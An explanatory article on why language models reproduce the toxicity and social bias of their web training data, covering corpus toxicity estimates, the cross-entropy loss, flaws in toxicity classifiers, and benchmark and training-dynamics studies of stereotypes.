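# Why language models reproduce the bias and toxicity of their online training data

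## What do language models learn from, and what counts as bias or toxicity?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to everything that could come next, and it can write whole essays by repeatedly picking one continuation, adding it to the end and predicting again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train them to predict an enormous quantity of human writing, much of it from the web, which contains insults and stereotypes as well as recipes and encyclopedias. The models reproduce some of each. A model might recognise insults, learn to imitate them anyway, and still decline to write one for a user. People often say that models reproduce insults and stereotypes because they "cannot tell good from bad", but that phrase doesn't distinguish between these abilities.

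### Tokens, corpora and the stages of training

A language model reads and predicts text in units called tokens, usually one for a common word and several for a rare one. Developers train the model on a collection of text called a corpus. Many corpora draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Luccioni and Viviano (2021) report in *What's in the Box?* that each monthly release holds 200 to 300 terabytes of text and that the archive over-represents younger English speakers from rich countries.

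Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model predicts the next token of a document, and the training procedure then adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Ordinary pretraining does not label any passage as good or bad. Developers can later continue this training on new text, which is called continual pretraining. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) did this with GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, using about 150,000 additional web documents.

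Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions instead of an answer. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, by training it on chosen conversations or rewarding the answers that people prefer. This stage uses far less text. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) pretrained a research model on 500 billion tokens and post-trained it on 300,000 conversations, about 145 million tokens, so pretraining supplied more than three thousand times as much text. They hypothesize that the usual assistant is "the nearest available interpolation of voices" in the corpus, and that post-training anchors it only lightly. Many of the classic toxicity results come from base models, which the public seldom uses, and a figure for a base model does not carry over to the assistant that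 a company builds from it.

### From the web page to the answer

Online text can affect a model's answers through the weights set during training. A 2015 comment that ended up in the training corpus changed those weights slightly, and deleting the comment now does not undo the change. An ordinary chatbot's weights stay fixed once training stops, so an insult that a user types today does not alter them unless the developer later collects the conversation for another round of training.

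Text can also reach a model through its context, which is everything the model reads when it answers, such as the user's message, earlier turns of the conversation, or a web page fetched by a search tool. To measure the effect of context, Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentence openings from web pages and had several base models complete each one 25 times. GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic completion for 88% of the toxic openings and for 48% of the harmless ones. Because the weights were the same in both cases, the whole difference came from the context.

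Chatbots can also draw on past conversations stored outside the model. Some older chatbots searched such a store for a sentence that a person had once typed and repeated it. Assistants with a memory feature save notes or old chats and add them to the context of a new chat. In both cases, abuse can reappear weeks later without any change to the weights, and it can reach other users if they share the store. People who say that Microsoft's chatbot Tay "learned" abuse from Twitter users in 2016 rarely specify which of these routes the abuse took.

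### Toxicity and social bias

Toxicity is rude, hateful, threatening or abusive language. Most research borrows its definition from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, which describes a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hate speech is narrower, since it attacks people for characteristics such as race or religion. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) criticize researchers for regularly measuring one and reporting the other. They also note that Jigsaw's definition requires both rudeness and a likely effect on readers, while its instructions to the people who labelled the training data required only one.

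Social bias is a systematic tendency to link a group of people with particular traits, roles or treatment. The insult "You're a moron and everybody here hates you" is toxic but targets no group. If a model writes a hundred courteous letters of reference, and calls the men brilliant and the women dependable, a toxicity classifier would have nothing to flag. No single letter proves bias, because the bias lies in the pattern across all hundred. Bias and toxicity overlap when, for example, somebody uses a slur to call a nationality thieves. Some papers merge the two, such as *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), which counts offensiveness, hate and bias as toxic content. Merging them is awkward because a developer can remove the insults from a model's output and leave the stereotypes in place.

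### Scoring toxicity

For most of the past decade, "toxic" has in practice meant a high score from Perspective API, Jigsaw's free automatic classifier. It scores text from 0 to 1, and researchers commonly call anything that scores 0.5 or higher toxic. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day, but the literature will still depend on it for years. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it.

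What does a score of 0.9 mean? Gehman and colleagues read it as a probability, because Jigsaw had calibrated the scores. Hartmann and colleagues object that it calibrated them on an artificial mixture, half toxic and half not. The objection has teeth. Suppose 0.9 really does mean nine chances in ten in such a mixture. In a corpus where 3% of texts are toxic, Bayes' rule gives

0.9 × 0.03 / (0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.97) ≈ 0.22,

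or about one chance in five. The scores are still useful for ranking texts. When Gehman and two co-authors judged 100 web documents by hand, their judgments correlated with Perspective's at 0.83, though on text that GPT-2 had written the figure dropped to 0.65. Comparisons over time are another matter, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a rescoring of the *RealToxicityPrompts* sentences with a later version, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%.

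Perspective and similar classifiers also make errors that affect some groups more than others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive, and that one widely used scoring service rated many drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Part of this bias comes from the annotators who label the data. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a popular open classifier also scored African American English as more toxic than standard American English, by a factor of 1.8 on average.

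Reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with affection or pride, are even harder to classify, because the same word can be an attack or a greeting. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators about 300 posts containing slurs against their own groups. The annotators barely agreed with one another, scoring between 0.06 and 0.21, depending on the slur, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) compared eight language-model systems with the annotators' majority vote and found agreement between −0.10 and 0.30. These low scores are partly due to the annotators' disagreement, which makes their majority vote an unreliable standard. But that disagreement doesn't explain why WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use, though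 its developers built it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

General-purpose language models are now replacing Perspective, and they make their own errors. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 label news comments that human raters had already judged. Among the comments the humans considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. It labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

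### Testing for stereotypes

Because bias is a pattern, tests for it work by comparison. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) contains 1,508 pairs of sentences written by American crowdworkers, covering nine kinds of bias, including race, gender, age and disability. One sentence in each pair is about a historically disadvantaged group, the other is about an advantaged group, and only the words that name the group differ. For example, a pair might contain "The old man couldn't work his phone" and "The young man couldn't work his phone". The tester checks which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) defines the stereotype score as the percentage of pairs in which that is the stereotypical sentence, so a model without a preference would score near 50%.

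StereoSet, a similar test, gives the model a context and three sentences: one stereotypical, one anti-stereotypical and one unrelated to the context. The unrelated sentence helps identify models that choose at random, which would otherwise appear perfectly fair. But the sentences also differ in structure and vocabulary, as *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) notes, so a model's preference may reflect the phrasing as much as the group. CrowS-Pairs avoids most of this problem but has others. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) lists its short, isolated sentences, its focus on the United States, and anti-stereotypical versions that can sound implausible for reasons unrelated to prejudice. Its designers also made it for models that fill in blanks, not the next-token predictors behind today's chatbots. Both tests record which sentence a model assigns a higher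 probability, and don't directly measure what an assistant would write to a user.

### How much toxic text do corpora contain?

Gehman and colleagues ran Perspective over GPT-2's training corpus and an open replica of it. Luccioni and Viviano tried three hate-speech detectors on 5.8 million pages of Common Crawl. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni to sort 3 million pages, one million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. C4 and FineWeb are filtered corpora derived from Common Crawl. Minder and colleagues used a safety classifier to grade documents in Dolma 3, an open corpus, from 0 to 5.

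| Corpus | Source | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's training documents | Gehman and colleagues | Perspective score of 0.5 or more | 4.3% |
| Open replica of that corpus | Gehman and colleagues | Perspective score of 0.5 or more | 2.1% |
| Common Crawl, late 2020 | Luccioni and Viviano | Hate speech, by three detectors | 4.0%, 5.2%, 6.4% |
| Common Crawl / C4 / FineWeb | Mendu and colleagues | Toxic in any of five categories of harm | 4.1% / 2.1% / 3.9% |
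| Dolma 3 | Minder and colleagues | Safety grade of 3 or more | 4.7% |

The figures are similar, but they count different things. More than half of what Mendu and colleagues call toxic in Common Crawl is sexual content, while hate and violence make up only 0.2% of pages. Luccioni and Viviano's detectors found at least twenty times as much hate speech in the same archive, though in an older sample. Much of the gap probably comes from pages *about* hatred, such as histories of riots, which Mendu and colleagues put in a separate "topical" class and which a word list cannot distinguish from hate speech. Luccioni and Viviano's word list flagged 6.4% of pages when they required three listed words, and 17.8% when they required only one.

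Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of any input. If that limit already applied in 2020, the GPT-2 figure describes only the openings of documents.

Minder and colleagues audited their classifier by having Claude Opus 4.6 regrade samples of the documents it had flagged. Of 975 documents with the worst grade, "severe", 61% turned out to be benign, such as domain registrations, chemical safety sheets and source code. Applying the audit's rates to the whole corpus lowers the 4.7% figure to between about 0.5% and 1.8%. This range leaves out whatever the classifier missed, which the audit did not measure. In 2023, Meta reported that another classifier had flagged about 0.2% of the training documents for its Llama 2 models. Given these errors in classification, that low figure is not evidence that Llama 2 was trained on cleaner web text than GPT-2.

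Yue and Vance's experiment shows that the share of comments counted as toxic depends on the rater. Crowd raters called 7.6% of 1.25 million news comments toxic. Asked the same question about the same comments, Haiku flagged 22%, and Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, flagged 57%.

Even a small percentage can be a lot of text, since 4.3% of GPT-2's roughly 8 million documents is about 340,000. Counting documents this way would not make sense for social bias, because a biography of a male engineer is harmless by itself and the skew comes from how many such biographies there are.

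## Why does the training objective copy good and bad text alike?

Pretraining turns counts like these into probabilities. If most of the engineers in a corpus are men, the model's prediction after "the engineer picked up" will lean towards "his". If one reply in ten on some forum is an insult, the model will predict insults in that forum's replies at roughly the same rate. Both results follow from the cross-entropy loss, which training minimises.

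### One training step

Suppose a document in the corpus reads "My neighbours moved here from Leeds and they are lovely", and training has reached the last word. The model reads the context, here everything before "lovely", and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Say "lovely" gets 0.05. The training procedure compares the prediction with the token that the writer actually used, and computes

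loss = −log(probability the model gave to the token that came next).

With natural logarithms, loss is measured in nats. A probability of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3.0 nats, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 1 gives zero.

The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression*, from Dive into Deep Learning, derives the gradient of the loss with respect to each token's score. The gradient is the predicted probability minus 1 for the token that occurred, and the predicted probability itself for every other token. Training then moves the scores in the opposite direction, so the score of "lovely" rises in proportion to 0.95, and the score of another token with a probability of 0.20 falls in proportion to 0.20. Training makes these changes by adjusting the weights that produce the scores, so one step also shifts the predictions in similar contexts.

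The procedure repeats this for every token of every document. If another document contains the sentence "The neighbours from Leeds are scum", the same rule raises the score of "scum".

*Diversity or Precision* (2025) shows that this rule amounts to rewarding a token only when it matches the one in the text. Other tokens are not penalized directly, and they lose probability only because all the probabilities must sum to 1. An insult therefore becomes less likely only when writers in similar contexts wrote something else.

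### Where the loss is lowest

Different writers continue the same words in different ways, so no prediction can be right every time. Let p(x) be the share of cases in which token x follows a given context in the data, and let q(x) be the probability that the model gives it. The average loss over all those cases splits into two parts:

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)].

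The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the writers are. It does not depend on q, so training cannot reduce it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model. By Gibbs' inequality, this is zero when q equals p for every token and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the proportions in the data.

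The textbook illustrates this with a blurry photo that is 60% likely to show a shirt and 40% likely to show a T-shirt. The best prediction is 60/40, and a confident "shirt" does worse on average. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright et al., 2026) applies the same reasoning to whole corpora, arguing that with enough representative data and enough training, a base model's predictions approach the distribution of what people wrote.

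### A phrase with a thousand continuations

Suppose a phrase about a group of people occurs in 1,000 texts, and the writer continues neutrally in 700, kindly in 200 and with hostility in 100. If, for simplicity, we treat these as three possible outcomes, the prediction with the lowest average loss is 70%, 20% and 10%. Its average loss is 0.802 nats, which is the entropy of the data.

Now take a better-mannered model that gives hostility only 1% and scales the other two up in proportion, to 77% and 22%. Its predictions are slightly better on 900 of the texts and much worse on the other 100. The KL divergence gives the balance:

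0.1 × ln(0.10 / 0.01) + 0.9 × ln(0.90 / 0.99) ≈ 0.230 − 0.086 = 0.144 nats.

The polite model gives hostility a probability of 1%. Each time the phrase appears, its loss is on average 0.144 nats higher than that of a model that gives hostility 10%, the rate in the data. During training, each of the 900 harmless texts pushes the polite model's score for hostility down by 0.01, a total of 9, and each of the 100 hostile texts pushes it up by 0.99, a total of 99. The net push is upward until the probability of hostility reaches 10%, where 900 downward pushes of 0.10 cancel 100 upward pushes of 0.90.

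| Probability given to hostility | Average loss (nats) | Excess over the minimum | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.168 | 0.367 | Hostility rises |
| 1% | 0.946 | 0.144 | Hostility rises |
| 5% | 0.822 | 0.021 | Hostility rises |
| 10% | 0.802 | 0 | No change on average |
| 30% | 0.918 | 0.116 | Hostility falls |

As the last row shows, the objective also penalizes a model that is more hostile than its data, so it does not favor abuse. If we swapped "kind" and "hostile" in the example, making 200 texts hostile and 100 kind, training would hold kindness at 10% just as strongly.

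The objective severely penalizes a model for leaving out any kind of text in its data. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) calls the loss a "coverage metric" because a model can only score well by covering as much of the data as possible. If the model gave hostility a probability of zero, the loss on the 100 hostile texts would be infinite. If it wasted 10% of its probability on continuations that nobody wrote, the loss would rise by only −ln 0.9, or about 0.105 nats. A model trained this way will therefore keep some probability on every kind of text in its corpus, including toxic text.

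The example leaves a gap, because the loss applies to tokens and a person can be hostile in thousands of different wordings. If the model matched the data at every token, its total probability for hostile passages would match too, since the probability of a passage is the product of its token probabilities. Real models only come close, but an argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) also covers them. The paper multiplies the model's probability for every text in a set by the same factor, then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. At a factor of 1, the slope of the loss with respect to that factor is the model's total probability for the set minus the data's. The paper applies this to texts above a probability threshold, but the calculation holds for any set. For the hostile texts above, the slope is 0.01 − 0.10 = −0.09. As long as the slope isn't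 zero, making hostile texts as a whole more or less likely would reduce the loss, and a model flexible enough to make that adjustment should learn to make it.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this idea. The researchers asked models factual questions repeatedly, grouped the answers by meaning ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and checked whether answers that came up 70% of the time were right about 70% of the time. For base models that answered in a word or a sentence, the two rates mostly matched across four model families and sizes from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, although nobody had trained the models for this. The researchers expect it to work only where a model can predict the class of its answer before writing it. They tested trivia and mathematics, not hostile text, but whether a reply is about to be hostile seems easier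 to predict than whether it will name the right capital.

### What the formula leaves out

The loss depends only on the token that the writer used and the probability that the model gave it. It has no term for whether the sentence is true, harmful or worth writing, so a token in a rant counts as much as one in an encyclopedia. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) contrasts people, who adjust their reading to the source, with language models, which "process all content as equivalent samples".

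Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, criticize the loss for treating any departure from the one recorded continuation as an error, even when the alternative means the same thing. If the writer put "mother", the probability that the model gave to "mom" increases the loss as much as the same amount of probability given to a slur.

The standard pretraining objective is the log-probability of the training documents, with no term for whether a text is acceptable. A developer's opinion of a text enters only through the decision to include it in the corpus. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compares this objective with five alternatives that add such a term, R, which scores how acceptable a passage is. In the toxicity experiment, R came from a separate classifier, and the researchers trained small models of GPT-2's design on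 3.3 billion tokens. The standard objective produced text with an average toxicity score of 0.0141. Marking each training sentence as good or bad according to R, then prompting the model for good ones, lowered the score to 0.0011 without removing any documents. Since the training text was the same, the difference came from the added judgement.

The training objective has no term for hostility, but it can still reward a model for detecting it. Angry threads continue differently from friendly ones, so a model that confuses the two will predict both badly. The objective does not reward the model for using this distinction to avoid producing hostile text.

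### Copying by setting and by author

In the equation above, p(x) is the proportion of continuations *after a given context*, so the model learns a separate set of proportions for every context it can tell apart. "The model copies its data" is therefore too crude a description. A model that reproduced the corpus-wide rate of abuse everywhere, in chemistry articles as well as flame wars, would have a very high loss. Contexts contain plenty of information about what sort of text will follow. When Gehman and colleagues compared news sites in the open replica of GPT-2's corpus, less reliable sites tended to have larger shares of toxic articles (a rank correlation of −0.35 between reliability and toxicity). Pages that people had shared on Reddit forums later banned or quarantined were also much more toxic than the rest.

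Gao and colleagues found that a language model wrote less toxic text when prompted with only a Wikipedia address. They had a 1.6-billion-parameter model with ordinary pretraining write 4,096 passages without a prompt, then more passages after the text "en.wikipedia.org". The effect was stronger in a second model, which they had trained with each document's web address placed before its text during most of pretraining. The address also affected that model's accuracy on a test of common-sense questions. It got 60.9% right after the address of a trivia site, 54.7% without any address, and 53.6% after the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board with a reputation for offensive posts.

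In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a model on C4, where Perspective classifies 0.6% of documents as toxic, compared with 4.3% in GPT-2's corpus. Without a prompt, the C4 model had a 16% chance of producing at least one toxic passage in 25 attempts, compared with 33% for GPT-2. After toxic prompts, however, the figures were 87% and 88%. The models differ in size and design, so the comparison is rough, but the pattern is what conditional learning predicts. Removing most of the abusive documents makes a model less likely to start an abusive passage, but it can still learn from the remaining documents what usually follows one.

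Context also contains clues about who is writing. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that a model can infer properties of the person likely to have written the context and use them to predict what comes next, even though it is trained only on documents, with no direct evidence of what their writers thought. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a web forum, where continuing a discussion well means simulating its participants, including their goals and personalities. Minder and colleagues point out that training favours such inferences because people's traits and values persist from one text to the next, so working out what sort of person is writing makes the rest easier to predict.

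Kang and colleagues express this as a mixture. Simplified to a limited number of author types, their formula is

P(next text | context) = Σ P(author type | context) × P(next text | context, author type).

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter, even though the model's weights stay the same. Suppose that 10% of the people who use the phrase from the earlier example are hostile writers, who follow it with hostility 64% of the time, and that everyone else does so 4% of the time. Overall, hostility follows in 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 10% of cases, as before. Now suppose that the phrase comes after a sneer that half of the hostile writers would write, but only 2% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the author is hostile rises from 10% to 74%, and the predicted rate of hostility rises from 10% to 48%. If the phrase instead comes after a scholarly footnote that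 5% of the hostile writers and half of the others would add, the predicted rate falls below 5%.

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes the same mechanism for false statements, in which models group sources such as the BBC and the New York Times by their shared beliefs and similar style. It leaves open whether such a group represents truth or only the surface features of truthful writing. Similarly, a model may recognize abusive authors by their spelling, punctuation and slang as much as by their malice, so a friendly message in a style common in abusive text could bring on hostile continuations. Prediction gives the model no incentive to separate style from malice if they nearly always occur together in the corpus.

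### Why abuse can follow a harmless prompt

Polite prompts mostly get polite answers, as we would expect if models adapt to their context. But when Gehman and colleagues had GPT-2 continue harmless prompts 25 times each, nearly half of the prompts led to at least one toxic continuation.

Much of this is due to repeated sampling. If each completion has an independent 2.6% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic completion in 25 is 1 − 0.974²⁵, or about 48%. (The real chance varies between prompts, which makes the average somewhat higher than 2.6%.) A model that perfectly matched the 700/200/100 example would have a 93% chance of writing at least one hostile continuation in 25 attempts. To reliably avoid this, it would have to write hostile continuations much less often than they appear in its training data.

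Abusive sentences also often begin with harmless words. Gehman and colleagues made their prompts by cutting real sentences in half, and found that the toxicity of the two halves was very slightly *negatively* correlated, at −0.08. Toxic language was usually confined to one half. This is partly because they took equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, so about half of the sentences scored 0.5 or more as a whole. If a sentence chosen for its toxicity begins harmlessly, the toxic part must come later. Only about 22,000 of the openings scored that high by themselves, so at least a third of the 77,000 "harmless" openings must come from toxic sentences. When GPT-2 continued one of these with abuse, it did what the original writer had done. Because the sample included so many toxic sentences, the experiment probably exaggerates how often an ordinary harmless sentence would lead to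 abuse.

Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that led every one of their unmodified models to write something with a toxicity score of at least 0.9. Many of these prompts were already toxic. The innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the beginning of a stock phrase, such as "full of". An opening quotation mark signals a change of speaker, so toxic words can follow even a sober sentence. Newspapers, for example, quote people saying things that their reporters would never write.

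Once a hostile phrase appears, it becomes part of the context. In the invented example, a single sneer raised the predicted rate of hostility from 10% to 48%, and the calculation is the same whether a person or the model wrote the sneer. If the model happens to pick a hostile phrase early in a passage, the rest can be much nastier than expected from the prompt. Developers' settings for picking tokens can also change how often rare continuations appear, so the output may not match the model's own probabilities.

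### How good is the copy?

A model would minimize the loss by matching the training distribution exactly, but training never achieves this. Most passages of any length occur only once in a corpus, so the model doesn't have 1,000 real continuations of the same passage to match. Kalai and colleagues note that an exact match would take a prohibitive amount of data. The model has to estimate how often each continuation occurs by pooling contexts that it treats as similar, and if it pools the wrong ones, it reproduces hostility from one setting in another.

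The proportions in which different continuations occur are harder to learn when more continuations are plausible. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) proved that, for the last layer of a language model, a context with k equally likely next tokens takes up about k times as much of the model's capacity as a context with one. It also takes longer to learn. The learning signal is noisier when there are many possible tokens, because the model gets only one of them each time it reads a context. They found signs of the same effects in language models trained on real data. This may favour stereotypes, because a cliché about a group nearly always ends the same way, while a sentence about a particular person can continue in many ways. Zucchet and colleagues did not test for that.

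Small errors can also add up. The loss measures predictions that follow text a person wrote, but a model writing a long passage predicts from its own earlier words, including its mistakes. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) restates a proof that, in the worst case, even a small cross-entropy offers little control over long outputs. None of this theory predicts the direction of the errors, so a real model may be somewhat more or less hostile than its data.

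Even so, the copy can be very close. Kang and colleagues had base models write the next message in conversations from Reddit and from two collections of chats with AI assistants, then compared the results with what people had written. The base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on MAUVE, a measure on which 1 means that two collections of text are statistically indistinguishable. But MAUVE compares the broad distribution of messages, so a model could get the frequency of something as rare as threats quite wrong with little effect on its score. Kang and colleagues warn that base models can produce harmful messages. They count this as realism for some purposes, since a simulated forum where nobody misbehaves would be useless for testing moderation.

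The post-trained versions of these models scored substantially lower. Nakkiran and colleagues likewise found that the confidence of post-trained models no longer reliably matched their accuracy. Post-training that rewards chosen answers replaces the cross-entropy loss with an objective that has a different minimum, so the argument that a model's probabilities settle at the proportions in its corpus applies only to base models.

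## How closely do outputs follow the toxicity and bias in the data?

If base models roughly reproduce the proportions in their corpora, a different corpus should produce different output. The easiest way to check is to compare existing models, but they differ in size and design as well as in their data, so a match between corpus and output might have another cause. Retraining a model on altered text gives much better evidence, but it takes far more compute, so most of these experiments use small models.

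### Five models compared

In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman and colleagues tested GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two versions of a model called CTRL. OpenAI had trained GPT-1 on books and the other two GPT models largely on web text. The test without prompts is more useful for judging what a model absorbed from its corpus than the tests with prompts, which produced the figures people usually quote. Each model received only a marker for the start of a text and wrote up to 20 tokens, 10,000 times. In a typical batch of 100 attempts, every model wrote at least one text that scored above 0.5 for toxicity. In a batch of 1,000, most models wrote at least one that scored above 0.9.

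The differences between the models roughly match the differences in their training text. GPT-1 needed the fewest attempts to write something toxic, and the books it was trained on contained a lot of toxic language. GPT-3 behaved much like GPT-2 despite being more than a thousand times larger, and OpenAI had built GPT-3's corpus to resemble GPT-2's. This suggests the text mattered more than the size, though five models are too few to be sure.

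The Wikipedia version of CTRL was clearly the least toxic of the five. Gehman and colleagues' description of the set-up shows that it was the same CTRL model with a different control code, a label that sets which source the model imitates, although they say at one point that it was trained on just Wikipedia. So the result shows that a model can keep separate proportions for separate contexts, as it did with Gao and colleagues' Wikipedia address, but it is little evidence about a model trained only on Wikipedia. The label's effect was also weak once a prompt followed it. The Wikipedia version wrote something toxic at least once in 25 attempts for 44% of harmless prompts, compared with 50% for the web version. For toxic prompts, the figures were 82% and 85%.

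### The worst of 25

These percentages are the share of prompts that led to *at least one* toxic completion in 25, which can be much higher than the share of completions that are toxic. A model that writes toxic text 1% of the time has a chance of 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%, of doing so at least once in 25 completions.

The measure also compresses differences between very toxic models. Doubling the rate per text from 1% to 2% raises the result from 22% to 40%, but doubling it from 10% to 20% only raises it from 93% to 99.6%. The benchmark's other measure, the average of the highest score among 25 completions, also focuses on the worst case. A company with millions of users has good reason to care about that, but the rate per text is more informative for comparing a model with its corpus.

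Without a prompt, every attempt starts from the same context, so we can use the formula in reverse. GPT-2 had a 33% chance of writing at least one toxic text in 25, which corresponds to a rate of 1.6% per text. This doesn't show that GPT-2 is less toxic than its corpus, where 4.3% of documents are toxic, because a document can run to thousands of words and these texts had at most 20 tokens. Gehman and colleagues also used a sampling method that drops the least likely tokens at each step, about a tenth of the total probability, so some rare words could not appear.

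### Training one model on cleaner or dirtier text

In the same paper, Gehman and colleagues came closer to testing cause and effect by continuing GPT-2's pretraining on web documents with low toxicity scores and, separately, on documents with high ones. For each version, the table gives the chance that at least one of 25 texts is toxic, and the rate per text implied by the unprompted figure.

| Version of GPT-2 | No prompt | Implied rate per text | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
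|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 1.6% | 48% | 88% |
| After non-toxic documents | 9% | 0.4% | 23% | 59% |
| After toxic documents | 93% | 10% | 77% | 96% |

The two retrained versions had the same design and starting weights, but one produced toxic text more than 25 times as often as the other, so the choice of documents must be responsible. However, Perspective both selected the documents and graded the results, so part of the improvement may come from avoiding words that Perspective rates as toxic, whether or not they are.

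The experiment tested only the two extremes, so it doesn't show that toxic output rises in proportion to the toxic share of the corpus. Training on clean documents also didn't undo what the model had already learned about how toxic passages continue. When given toxic prompts, it still wrote something toxic more often than not.

### When stereotypes appear in training

The most detailed record of social bias during training is *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* by Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026). They tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Their main tests were StereoSet and a revised version of CrowS-Pairs with 1,677 pairs, and they adjusted the scores on both for sentence length.

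The table follows OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, through its pretraining on 4 trillion tokens. The last column measures language ability, roughly as the probability the model gives to the correct final word of a story passage in the LAMBADA test.

| Training step | Share of pretraining | Stereotypical sentence preferred (CrowS-Pairs) | Language ability (LAMBADA) |
|---|---|---|---|
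| 0 | 0% | 46.1% | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 54.9% | 0.07 |
| 130,000 | 6.8% | 58.1% | 0.15 |
| 1,050,000 | 55% | 61.1% | 0.19 |
| 1,907,359 | 100% | 59.7% | 0.21 |

Yahia and colleagues found that the model acquired its bias in the first 130,000 steps, or about 7% of pretraining. The bias score rose by 13.6 points in all, and almost two-thirds of that rise happened in the first 0.5% of pretraining. After step 130,000, the score fluctuated between about 57% and 61%, and post-training barely changed it.

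Bias and language ability rose together, with a correlation of 0.90 across 40 checkpoints. Yahia and colleagues conjecture that stereotypes are frequent word patterns, which the model learns the same way it learns the rest of the language. The correlation alone is weak support for this, because any two quantities that rise quickly and then level off will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated.

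Their analysis of word co-occurrence is more persuasive. It uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words appear near each other than they would by chance:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))].

One test item used by Yahia and colleagues describes Italy as full of either "lazy" or "diligent" people. If "Italy" and "lazy" appear within 40 words of each other twice as often as chance predicts, and "Italy" and "diligent" half as often, the PMI values are 1 and −1, and the difference of 2 measures how far the corpus leans towards the stereotype. Yahia and colleagues calculated this difference for each test item from samples of the model's training text. They then checked whether the model favoured the stereotype more strongly on items where the corpus did, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length.

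There was no such relationship at the start of training. From step 2,000 onwards it was positive and statistically significant on both tests, in OLMo 2 1B and in Pythia 1B, an open model of similar size from the research group EleutherAI. It also held for most types of bias when each was considered separately. Differences in model size or design cannot explain the relationship, because the comparison is between sentences within a single model.

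It is still a correlation, though. PMI only counts how often words appear together, so "nobody who has worked in Italy thinks people there are lazy" adds to the count for the stereotype. And some sentences in these tests may be more natural English than their counterparts, which would raise both their probability and the number of times their words appear together.

### What a stereotype score can show

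A score of 50% on CrowS-Pairs is supposed to mean that a model has no preference for stereotypical sentences. But OLMo 2 1B scored 46.1% before any training, when its weights were random. Its scores in some categories were even further from 50%. It preferred the stereotypical sentence in 57% of the pairs about gender, 28% of those about sexual orientation and 21% of those about religion.

An untrained network with random weights probably gives nearly every token the same probability, so its religion score depends on how the names of the groups are spelled and how they split into tokens. By the end of pretraining, the score had doubled to 43%. This is hard to interpret, because a score below 50% suggests a slight bias against stereotypes, while the increase suggests a growing preference for them. The effect of spelling presumably fades as the model learns, but nobody knows how much of it is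 left at the end.

The scores also vary with the random seed, which sets a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. Yahia and colleagues tested ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters each, which had the same corpus and design but different seeds. Overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged from 46% to 65%, but that category has only 72 pairs, so the gap amounts to 14 pairs. The seed that came closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs was not the one that came closest on StereoSet.

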